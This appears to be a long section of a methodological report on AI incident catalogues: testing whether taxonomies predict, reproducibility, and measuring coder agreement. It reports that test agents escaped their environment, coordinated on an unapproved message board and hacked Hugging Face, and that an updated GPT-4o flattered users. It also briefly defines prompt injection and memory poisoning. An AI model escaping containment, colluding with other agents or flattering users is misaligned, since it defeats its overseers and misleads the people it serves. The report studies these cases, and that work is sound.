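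Lambda can be 0 even when the classes are useful. Suppose people lost money in 45 of the 50 cases in A and 30 of the 50 in B. The best guess is now "yes" for both classes, so a guesser makes 25 errors whether or not they know the class, and lambda is 0. An insurer would still want to know that people lost money in 90% of the cases in A and 60% of those in B.

Lambda is also easy to inflate. If the designers had defined class A as "financial fraud", it would have predicted lost money almost perfectly without telling anyone anything new, so the predicted feature has to be one that the definition leaves open. The calculation also describes only the 100 cases already collected, and the classes are projectible only if the next 100 cases turn out similarly.

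### Sixteen failures and a rule

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) is the most direct attempt to predict from a list of AI failures, and it appeared two years before McGregor started his spreadsheet. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft is presumably a joke name. The paper's timeline of 16 failures from 1959 to 2016 includes a nuclear early-warning system that falsely reported an attack in 1983 and the Microsoft chatbot Tay.

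The paper draws one general rule from the timeline, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and applies it to newer systems and to some that didn't exist yet. It predicts that joke-writing software will sometimes fail to be funny, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor wouldn't, and that a robot explorer on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

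The rule is hard to prove wrong because "eventually" sets no deadline. If a system has worked perfectly for ten years, a defender of the rule can say that its failure is still to come. The paper itself says, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Popper criticised theories that were protected from refutation in this way. Most of the specific predictions aren't risky either. For example, people would expect software to sometimes tell a bad joke even without a timeline of AI failures.

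The prediction about hiring software is better. Yampolskiy expected it to be systematically biased and therefore to hire low performers. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. That matches the first half of the prediction but isn't evidence of how well the people the tool favoured would have performed. Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015, but the public didn't know, so his claim could still count as a prediction in Dellsén's sense.

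Yampolskiy's larger claim was that AI failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to the systems' capability. The claim could have been wrong, because more capable systems might have failed less. But he gave no unit for capability or severity and didn't say whether "frequent" meant per year or per use, so a critic and a supporter could both claim to be right using the same figures.

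The evidence for the claim was also weak. The paper describes the timeline as having an "exponential trend", and ten of the 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016, but a collector who remembered recent news best would produce the same pattern. The timeline also lists only the first occurrence of each failure, so a rising curve would show that new kinds of failure were appearing faster, not that AI was failing more often. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, repeated the forecast of a steady rise.

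### Expert worries and recorded incidents

If experts understand how AI fails, the risks they worry about should bear some relation to what goes wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. It started with about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe the models they share on Hugging Face, and used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks. It compared these with 967 risks named by researchers, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The study sorted all three sets into the repository's seven domains, using GPT-4o for the developers' risks and the incidents.

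| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and models that don't work well (37%). These are real problems, accounting for 27% and 24% of the incidents, but developers largely overlooked fraud and other deliberate misuse.

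The developers' column is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others and Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison. The percentages therefore partly measure which model cards people copied most.

The comparison doesn't test a forecast, because many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their cards, and nobody had asked the developers or the researchers to predict what would go wrong next. Rao and colleagues also don't treat it as an error when researchers give a risk more attention than its share of incidents. They call too little attention, as with malicious use, a blind spot, but they call the extra attention to socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and journalists are less likely to report them. They may be right. If so, socioeconomic harm should make up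 a larger share of incidents in a few years, and someone could record that prediction now, with a date.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a ranked list of the ten most important security risks for software built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help to lead the list project, compared the expert ranking behind the 2026 list with recorded incidents.

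About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson took their incidents mainly from databases of software vulnerabilities, with a few hundred from the AIAAIC Repository. They used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into classes, and a statistical model to correct the count in each class for the labelling errors they had measured.

The experts' ranking hardly agreed with the ranking based on incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incidents. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. Misinformation came second in the incidents and thirteenth with the experts.

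A mismatch like this doesn't prove the experts wrong. They scored importance, and a risk can be important because it would be disastrous or because companies spend heavily to prevent it. Lambros and Wilson suggest that successful prompt injections are rarer in the records because developers defend against them. The labels are also uncertain. One person checked 1,200 incidents by hand, and the judgements he made before seeing the models' labels differed from their consensus 75% of the time.

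Like Rao and colleagues, Lambros and Wilson used incidents that were already on record. Their data could still be the starting point for a real test. The practitioners ranked the risks before the list was published in August 2026, so someone could compare their ranking with the incidents of the following year. But the practitioners would first have to say which risks they expected to cause the most incidents, which is a different question from the one they answered.

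### Forecasts that nobody has scored

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as a young field, concerned mostly with generalising and finding causes, and notes that other safety-critical fields already forecast incidents. A few numerical forecasts for AI exist. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues made some from the AI Incident Database, though they were mainly interested in classifying the stages a type of harm passes through.

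The forecast for self-driving vehicles was 0.8 incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The lower bound is impossible, since a month can't have a negative number of incidents. The upper bound isn't a very risky prediction, because almost any ordinary month would fall below it. The database had no such incidents in 57% of the earlier months and never more than four in one month.

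Three statistical models forecast deepfake incidents for the 12 months after September 2025. The first gave 2.6 incidents a month (with an interval from 0 to 6), the second 8.8 (5 to 12) and the third 16.4 (12 to 21). The first and third forecasts can't both be right, so at least one of them risks being wrong in the way Popper wanted. Together, though, the three intervals cover everything from 0 to 21 incidents a month. Abraham and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the future is and recommend planning for several scenarios.

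Both forecast periods are now over, and scoring the forecasts would take little more than a current copy of the database. No published study seems to have scored a forecast drawn from an AI incident database against later entries, so neither the claim that catalogues can predict nor the claim that they have failed to do so has been tested.

A good score would also need careful interpretation, because we could forecast database entries very well and learn mainly about what journalists cover and editors file. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's vehicle department, and found a correlation of only 0.12.

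Computer security is further ahead. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) forecasts how many software vulnerabilities will enter a public database, the kind of catalogue on which McGregor modelled his own. It tests its models on a period left out of their training data, from September 2018 to September 2020. It also warns about earlier work that mixed old and new records in both the training and test data. The training data for such a model may include information about products that didn't exist on the date it is supposedly forecasting from, in which case its score will overstate its accuracy.

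### Do new cases fit the old classes?

A taxonomy implies at least one prediction, that new cases will fit its classes, even if its designer never states it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), by Peter Scott and Yampolskiy, makes this prediction openly. It examines past failures and offers a scheme for classifying future ones, to make choosing a response easier.

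*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on fit, though it classifies responses to failures rather than the failures themselves. The researchers started with an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which has 23 subcategories drawn from 13 published frameworks. They used a language model to read 9,705 news articles from three incident catalogues and extract what people had done about each failure. Many of these actions didn't fit MIT's taxonomy, so the researchers added nine subcategories, including one for court action and one for companies that deny responsibility. The language model then assigned 23,994 labels, 14,365 from the old subcategories and 9,629 from the new ones.

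Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a "67% expansion of the original subcategories". But the number of subcategories grew from 23 to 32, which is 39%. The 67% comes from dividing the new labels by the old ones:

9,629 / 14,365 = 0.67

It's fair to say that the longer list accommodates 67% more labels than the old subcategories received. For judging the old taxonomy, the more useful figure is the share of all labels that fell outside it:

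9,629 / 23,994 = 0.40

MIT's taxonomy therefore missed about 40% of what people did. This is a real test, because its designers worked from published advice and didn't fit it to these articles. The 40% may overstate the taxonomy's failure a little, because a coder that can choose "court action" may use that label for responses it would otherwise have put in an old subcategory. Denying responsibility also isn't a way to reduce risk, so the designers of a risk-reduction taxonomy had no reason to include it.

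The extended taxonomy hasn't passed any such test, because Popchanovska and colleagues built the nine new subcategories from the same articles they then labelled.

A taxonomy can also fit poorly because someone has used it outside its subject. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer checked incidents by hand and found that about 38% belonged in none of the 20 OWASP classes. Many of these were failures such as biased hiring tools, which a list of security risks in language models was never meant to cover.

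Vague classes make it easy for a taxonomy to fit its cases. An "other" class would fit every case, and MIT's causal labels come close, since the same ones fit both Incident 72 and the Toyooka bus. A taxonomy has to be able to exclude some cases, and people have to be able to learn something about a case from its class.

### Do systems change too fast?

A critic could accept all this and still object that AI changes too quickly for old cases to be a guide. Sulphur melts at the same temperature every year, but a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026 are different machines, and a catalogue can't contain failures of systems that nobody has built yet.

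Past incident records can be a poor guide to future failures. OWASP's experts ranked "persistent memory poisoning", an attack that plants false information in what an AI system remembers between sessions, fourth. Lambros and Wilson found almost no incidents of it, and they think the records haven't caught up. The AI Incident Database gained about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month from March 2017 to June 2020, and 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025. Extending the earlier rate would have underestimated the later one by a factor of more than 30.

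Some failures, however, keep recurring. Popchanovska and colleagues list several lawyers whose court filings cited cases that a chatbot had made up. In 2023, a court fined two lawyers a total of $5,000 over six invented citations. Courts later penalised a lawyer in Texas, another in Utah and a firm in California, which had to pay $31,000 in 2025. Lawyers continued to file invented cases while developers released several generations of models over those two years.

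This class probably lasts because its definition depends on people as much as on software. A chatbot produces something that looks like a citation, and a busy lawyer doesn't check it. Better models may make invented citations rarer, but they also give the lawyer less reason to check. A class that depended on a quirk of one model would be more likely to disappear when the developer replaced that model. A class can also support some inferences and not others. A reader of the 2023 case could reasonably have expected courts to punish the next lawyer, but could not have predicted how much the punishment would cost.

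Recurring failures give only a partial answer, since people notice them because they recur. If engineers fixed a kind of failure in 2021, people stop writing about it, and nobody reports that it has disappeared. To find out how quickly classes of failure go out of date, someone would have to list all the classes in use in, say, 2020 and count how many still gain new cases. The rate could easily differ between faulty citations and attacks on software.

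### A fair test

None of the attempts so far has tested whether a catalogue's classes are projectible, meaning that patterns found in a class's past cases also hold for its new ones. A fair test would fix the classes in advance, use past cases in each class to predict features of the next year's cases, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of predictions that ignore the classes.

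The maintainers would publish the taxonomy and codebook on an announced date and promise not to change them during the test. They would also choose a few features that the class definitions don't specify but that news reports usually mention, such as whether anyone lost money or the company withdrew the system. For each class, they would publish the probability of each feature, calculated from past cases.

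When new cases arrive, one coder would assign each to a class using a description that leaves out the features, and another would record the features. Otherwise, a coder who knows that a victim lost money may choose the class that usually goes with lost money. The second coder should wait at least six months for the features to become public, since Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its reports.

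The Brier score is a common way to mark such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. In the imaginary catalogue, a forecaster who ignores the classes predicts a 55% chance of lost money for every case. One who uses them predicts 90% for class A and 20% for class B. If next year's 100 cases turn out like the first 100, the score is 0.2475 without the classes and 0.125 with them, so using the classes cuts the error by about half. In the version with rates of 90% and 60%, where lambda was 0, using the classes still improves the score by 12%.

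Almost any taxonomy that separates car crashes from deepfakes will predict better than one overall average, so the maintainers should also compare theirs with a simple alternative, such as sorting cases by type of product. If 32 disorders with Latin names predict no better than "chatbot, car, camera or other", they aren't adding much to the predictions. The maintainers should also report how many cases fitted no class, because otherwise they could improve their score by leaving out cases that are hard to classify.

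This test avoids one of the worst problems with catalogues, because it doesn't require anybody to know how many failures occurred. It involves predicting only what a case will be like, given that it reaches the catalogue. The results would apply only to reported cases, and they could change if editors began to admit different kinds of cases. But such results are enough for McGregor's product manager, who doesn't need a count of all failures.

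Researchers could run a version of this test on old data. CSET finished its first set of classes in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Researchers could estimate the probabilities from the incidents CSET had coded by then and score them on incidents from 2023 onwards. A human coder should sort the incidents, or at least check the sorting, because a language model trained on news since 2021 may match a description to an incident whose outcome was in its training data.

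## What reproducibility means for a catalogue

To test CSET's 2021 classes on later incidents, researchers would need a July 2021 copy of the AI Incident Database, because editors may have merged or rewritten records since. Others would also need to be able to repeat the calculation and get the same scores. Researchers call this reproducibility, but they use the word in several senses.

### The definitions

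This report uses the definitions in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). A result is *reproducible* if repeating the analysis with the same data, methods, code and conditions gives consistent results. It is *replicable* if a new study of the same question, with its own data, gives a consistent result. Someone who counts 962 incidents in the March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database has reproduced the figure in *From Incidents to Insights*. A new search of the news, done from scratch, would replicate the database if it produced a similar list.

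Other bodies have used the words the other way round. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, used "replicability" for repeating a result with the original author's materials and "reproducibility" for repeating it with newly built ones. It swapped the two terms in 2020. Some fields make no distinction, so readers have to check what an author means by either word.

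A reproducible result can still be wrong. The National Academies compare such measurements to arrows that land close together in the wrong part of the target. If an editor enters the same crash twice, everyone who counts the entries gets the same inflated total.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, tried to avoid the confusion by naming three senses:

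- *Methods reproducibility* means that other people can follow the same procedures with the same data and get the same results.
- *Results reproducibility* means that a new study, with procedures as close as possible to the original ones, gets the same results.
- *Inferential reproducibility* means that people draw similar conclusions from a repeated study or a fresh analysis of the original one.

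The first two roughly match the National Academies' terms. Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by "reproducibility"?* illustrates the third, which is easy to overlook, with two researchers who know of exactly the same studies but may still believe different things. Similarly, two readers of a chart of AI incidents could agree on every number, yet one could conclude that AI is getting more dangerous and the other that newspapers are more interested in it.

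A catalogue can be reproducible in some respects and not in others. Someone else could try to reproduce the search for cases, the labelling, the count or the failures themselves. The count is the easiest to reproduce.

### Recalculating the totals

To let others check a total, a catalogue's maintainers have to publish a *snapshot* (a complete copy of the data from a known date) and the code or filters that produced the total. The check succeeds if it gives exactly the same number. A different number means that someone made a mistake or used a different copy, so it isn't evidence about AI.

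The AI Incident Database publishes such snapshots, and its instructions for developers explain how to load one into a working copy of the database on another computer. The live website keeps changing, so Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to record the date of the snapshot they used. For example, if an editor merges two spellings of a company's name, the company's incident count can rise without any new incident.

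Published figures often lack an exact date. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the database holds "more than 1000 archived incident reports". It also cites MIT's tracker for a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. These figures can both be true, but only the second is precise enough to be worth checking. But someone who counted 1,371 incidents in a snapshot from that month still couldn't tell whether MIT had miscounted or had used a copy from a different week.

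Our World in Data keeps an archived copy, dated 4 March 2026, of its chart of incidents per year. Anyone can confirm what the chart displayed that day, but they would need a snapshot of the database to find out which incidents made up each total.

A newer catalogue has made its arithmetic easier to check. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. They froze the collection on 5 September 2026 and prepared the data together with the code for every statistic and figure. One of their main results concerns the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 81 of them:

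81 / 336 = 0.24

Anyone with the frozen file can count the 81 and the 336, and look up the record behind each one.

A snapshot is also more useful if it contains the evidence. The AI Incident Database stores the full text of articles, so a snapshot should still have the text after a newspaper takes the page down. The Agent Incident Registry holds only short excerpts and links, which avoids republishing other people's work but means many links may no longer work for a researcher in 2035.

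### Repeating the search

Repeating the search for cases is much harder. Sam Yoon's first searches for the AI Incident Database relied on Google, whose results change constantly. Someone who ran the same searches today would get different articles, even about the same events.

For others to repeat a search, the editors need to record their sources, search terms, languages and dates, and which version of the admission rules they used. Even then, two careful teams won't produce identical lists. A reasonable standard is that the second team finds most of the same incidents, and that the incidents found by only one team don't differ much in kind from the rest. If the lists barely overlap, each team has probably found only a small share of the incidents that exist. If one list contains far more incidents from, say, India, the difference probably comes from the other team's sources or languages.

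The Agent Incident Registry shows how much a catalogue's results can depend on a single source. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. One security research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the calculation above. Without those records, the share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%. A second team that followed the admission rules perfectly but overlooked one website could report a noticeably different result.

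After the search, an editor decides which cases to admit. To repeat these decisions, a second editor needs the rejected submissions as well as the accepted ones. A second editor who sees only the accepted cases could agree with all of them even if the first editor had wrongly rejected many others.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to note important departures from the rules, but they don't seem to require a public list of rejected submissions. Kumar and colleagues keep a fuller record of their candidates. Their search produced 602, and their files show how merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They also list separately 52 leads for which they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. A full check would also need the candidates that an editor ruled out as irrelevant.

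A catalogue could reasonably decline to publish rejected submissions in full, because some will contain false accusations and others will name victims in cases that turned out to have nothing to do with AI. But it could still publish the link, the date and a one-line reason for rejection for most of them, and give the complete file to researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

If a second editor would have admitted many of the cases the first rejected, the rules are unclear or the first editor wasn't following them. The rules may also have changed between the two reviews. The AI Incident Database's current guide dates from October 2026, so an editor who applied it to submissions from 2023 would be testing the new rules as well as the original decisions.

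### Repeating the labels

Others can repeat the labelling only if the maintainers publish the codebook, the text that the coders read, and the label each coder chose before any discussion. The labelling is reproducible if new coders choose the same labels much more often than they would by chance. If they don't, the definitions may be vague, the articles may not contain the necessary facts, or somebody may have been careless. Reading the cases the coders disagreed on is usually the best way to find out which.

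The new coders need to work without seeing the old labels, because a reviewer who sees "safety failure" next to a case is likely to let it stand unless it is clearly wrong. A second person checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore rightly report no agreement figure and say that the check doesn't measure independent agreement. An independent recount would also be useful because the researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents.

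A test that changes both the cases and the labelling can be hard to interpret. Lambros and Wilson took 46 incidents involving AI agents that a different group had collected, and sorted them with the taxonomy they had used for their main set. They report that this "reproduced 26% of the label assignments", and they call it corroboration, not proof. Even "corroboration" seems too strong for 26%. The low figure could come from the classes, the labelling, or differences between agent failures and the mostly ordinary software vulnerabilities in the main set. To separate these explanations, someone would have to relabel the same 46 incidents.

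### When the coder is a withdrawn model

A language model may be a good coder for this purpose because anyone can give it the same article and the same instructions, but only as long as the model is available.

Only OpenAI can run the models behind the OECD's monitor, and companies regularly withdraw old models. Once OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the step that classifies events as incidents or hazards. The OECD's method page also lists only the models' general names, and OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o. To repeat the process, a researcher would also need access to Event Registry's archive of news articles.

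The OECD's reprocessing of its older entries is sensible, but it may change the totals that the monitor gives for past years. An economist who published a total for 2023 using the old entries can then reproduce it only if she or the OECD kept a copy of them.

The maintainers could save the exact instructions they gave the model and its answer for every article, including the articles it rejected. Other people could then recalculate the totals and have human coders check a sample, even if the model is no longer available. The maintainers could also use a model whose *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are free to download, because a company can't withdraw copies that other people already have. Before switching models, they could run the old one and the new one on the same month of news. If the new model admits 20% more events, readers will know not to interpret a similar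 increase after the switch as a rise in AI failures.

### Repeating the failure itself

A laboratory scientist who doubts a result would want to see it happen again. This is possible for some AI failures. If somebody reports that a model with downloadable weights invents court cases when asked a certain legal question, anyone can download the same weights, ask the same question and check whether the model invents cases again.

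One attempt isn't enough, though, because of *random sampling*. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring likelier ones. Each choice affects the probabilities for the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. An unchanged model can therefore answer a question correctly one day and invent a court case the next. Users can often turn this randomness down, but small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic may still change some answers.

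The useful thing to repeat is therefore the failure rate over many attempts, or *runs*. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* separate runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model invents a case 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no invented case in 20 runs is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. A sceptic who tried 20 times and saw none would have little reason to call the original report false. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs. If there are no failures in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below about 1%.

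Rates also let two teams compare their results fairly. If one team finds 50 failures in 1,000 runs and another finds 62, chance can easily explain the difference. If the second team finds 110, chance is a very poor explanation. The teams may have used different settings or model versions, or judged the answers differently. To find out, they would need to publish the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for what counts as a failure.

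Most entries in an incident catalogue don't include a failure rate. A screenshot of a chatbot's terrible advice is good evidence that the chatbot gave the advice once, but it is almost no guide to how often it gives such advice.

Other failures can't be repeated because the system is no longer publicly available. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The updated chatbot flattered its users so much that it praised obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Users had saved many examples, but OpenAI didn't release the weights of that version, so nobody outside the company can ask it the same questions again. The name doesn't identify the version either, since the versions before and after the update were also called GPT-4o. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change a great deal and keep its brand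 name.

Researchers could still test the explanation without bringing back the update. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A team could train two copies of a freely available model, one with such a signal and one without, and measure how often each praises bad business plans. If the first copy praised bad plans much more often, that would support OpenAI's explanation. If it didn't, the explanation might be wrong, or it might depend on something particular to GPT-4o.

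Physical accidents can be partly reproduced. It would be too dangerous to repeat the accident in Toyooka, where a bus carrying six passengers swerved near a stone wall. But if the bus recorded what its sensors detected, engineers could feed the recording into the same software and see whether it makes the same decision.

### Two reports on one attack

Several people can independently investigate an event even if nobody can repeat it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety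 organisation.

The two reports agree on the outline. The agents communicated with each other in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and they attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unapproved message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

The METR and OpenAI reports differ in coverage and detail. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's report has 91 pages on the single week of the attack, while OpenAI's has 38 pages and covers about two months in less depth. OpenAI also quotes almost none of the agents' own reasoning, while METR quotes it directly, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The longer period matters for questions of blame because OpenAI admitted that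 one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May and that early signals could have led it to respond sooner, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

The agreement between the reports would be stronger evidence if they had drawn on separate sources. OpenAI decided which week METR's team could study and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. If OpenAI's records were missing something, both reports would probably miss it. The outside report is therefore a check on OpenAI's analysis more than on its evidence. Hugging Face presumably has its own records of the attack, and a third report based on those would test the evidence as well as the analysis.

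Even the analysis could have been more independent, because METR's team read the material with help from AI models similar to those that had carried out the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the press that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". It would therefore be worth repeating the analysis with a different model or more people.

The two reports also illustrate inferential reproducibility. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI treats the attack as a mostly ordinary engineering problem, and he strongly disagrees with that view. He and OpenAI could agree on every event in the timeline and still disagree about what the events mean.

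The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let independent experts run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Investigators could try to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, which they can't learn from logs alone.

Most incidents get no outside investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse an incident if the records stay inside the company. It adds that under a draft of the European Union's code of practice, AI companies would commit to reconstructing the chain of events behind a serious incident as far as they can and giving it to the authorities. That would let a regulator check a company's account, although the public might never see the records.

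### Should anyone expect unique events to replicate?

Some philosophers think researchers ask for replication too often. Sabina Leonelli, who argued that some classifications are theories, says in *Rethinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (2018) that reproducibility serves different purposes in different kinds of research, and that treating it as a general mark of quality can do harm. A computer program should give the same output each time, but an anthropologist who lives among the people she studies expects another observer to notice different things. She describes her own position so that readers can take it into account, rather than trying to remove the difference.

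In *The Limits of Replicability* (2020), Stephan Guttinger examined the view that replicability is a proper standard for some research but not all. He pointed out that people who hold this view have to say where the standard applies, because otherwise anyone with a shaky result could claim to work in a field where replication isn't appropriate.

Rik Peels and Lex Bouter take nearly the opposite view. In *The Possibility and Desirability of Replication in the Humanities* (2018), they argue that scholars in fields such as history should replicate much more of their work. They distinguish an event from the study of it in reply to the objection that history deals with unique events. Although a battle happens only once, a second historian can go back to the archives and ask the same question about it.

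Studying a single object a second time can correct a mistake. In 1991, the Van Gogh Museum decided that the painting *Sunset at Montmajour* wasn't by Van Gogh. The museum studied it again two decades later, with better techniques and more evidence from his letters, and announced in 2013 that Van Gogh had painted it.

In 2018, Sarah de Rijcke and Bart Penders objected to Peels and Bouter's proposal. They argued that humanities scholars often look for meaning, where several interpretations can be valuable, and that demanding replication would favour the kinds of work that can most easily be replicated.

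Peels and Bouter are right about most of the work of cataloguing. "The bus hit a wall on 9 November" is a claim about a unique event, but anyone can check it against the city's notice. The uniqueness of the crash doesn't excuse an editor from recording how it was found and classified for the database.

Leonelli's argument is stronger when a label expresses a value judgement. Two coders could disagree, for example, about whether the Palestinian checkpoint system harms everyone or only the people it misidentifies. A stricter codebook could make their labels consistent by requiring the narrower definition, but this would hide a real disagreement about what harm is. Recording both labels and the reason for each would be better.

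This also suggests an answer to Guttinger's difficulty: we can set a standard for each part of cataloguing instead of deciding whether cataloguing as a whole should be replicable. Totals should always be reproducible, a search should be replicable within limits, and some judgements of harm may reasonably differ while people disagree about ethics.

### How to replicate one year

A team that wanted to replicate the AI Incident Database's record of 2025 could publish the following plan before starting. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions, but the team should set them in advance so that it can't adjust them to suit the results.

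1. **Fix the data.** Choose one snapshot and publish its date along with a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Include every incident that the database dates to 2025 and leave out issues. List any incidents that editors have merged.

2. **Recalculate the totals.** Two people separately write code to count the incidents by month, country and type of harm. Their numbers have to match each other and the published ones exactly. The team explains every difference before going on.

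3. **Repeat the admission decisions.** Draw 200 accepted and 200 rejected submissions at random, remove the decisions and mix them together. Two editors who had no part in the original decisions judge all 400 under the rules in force in 2025. They then judge them again under the October 2026 guide, which shows how much the change of rules matters. With 200 cases in each group, the agreement rate for that group is accurate to within about seven percentage points. If the database hasn't kept its rejected submissions, the team reports that it couldn't do this step.

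4. **Repeat the search.** Pick 12 weeks of 2025 at random. The database grew by about 35 incidents a month between January 2025 and March 2026, so these weeks should contain very roughly 100. A new team searches a fixed list of news archives in at least three languages, without looking at the database, and applies the same admission rules. It then counts the incidents that both searches found and those that only one of them found. The search counts as a success if the new team finds at least 70% of the database's incidents for those weeks, and if the share of each main type of harm differs by less than ten points between the two lists.

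5. **Repeat the labels.** Two new coders independently label 200 incidents from the saved articles, without seeing the existing labels. If a language model chose the original labels, the team also publishes its instructions and its saved answers.

6. **Repeat the failures where possible.** Go through the same 200 incidents and mark those in which the exact system is still available and a test would be safe. Run each of these at least 300 times and publish the failure rate. For the others, record why a test is impossible, such as "model withdrawn" or "physical accident".

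7. **Repeat the conclusions.** Give the finished tables to two analysts who haven't spoken to each other. Each writes a page on what changed between 2024 and 2025 and how confident they are about it.

The team should report these results separately. The National Academies expect recalculated results to match almost perfectly, but treat replication as a matter of degree. A single pass or fail for the whole catalogue would mix these two standards. Suppose the totals match exactly and the editors agree on 90% of submissions, but the new search finds 80 incidents that the database doesn't have. The database's arithmetic and admission rules would be reliable, and a company could still use its cases to write safety requirements. But a journalist shouldn't use its total to say how many AI failures made the news in 2025.

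## How far coders agree

The plan for replicating a year requires two people to label the same 200 incidents independently, and they won't choose the same class every time. There are several ways to score their agreement, and one set of labels can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Scoring two coders

The simplest score is *raw agreement*, the share of cases that both coders label the same way. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved physical harm.

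| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 5 | 5 |
| First coder says no | 5 | 85 |

The two coders agree on 5 + 85 = 90 of the 100 incidents, so raw agreement is 90%. But each coder said "no" to 90 incidents, so they would agree most of the time even without reading them. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would both have said "yes" to about 1% of the incidents (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" to about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), giving about 82% agreement by chance.

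In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a score that allows for luck, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the coders' improvement on chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

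Now suppose physical harm is common. Both coders say "yes" to 45 incidents and "no" to another 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying "yes" to five, as before. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80.

*High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called this sort of result a paradox, because coders who disagree equally often can get very different scores. Kappas for a rare class and a common one therefore aren't directly comparable. The low score in the first example still reflects a real problem. At least one coder saw physical harm in 15 incidents, and the coders agreed on only five of those. The 90% agreement hides this, and it matters to anyone who wants a list of the incidents in which AI injured somebody.

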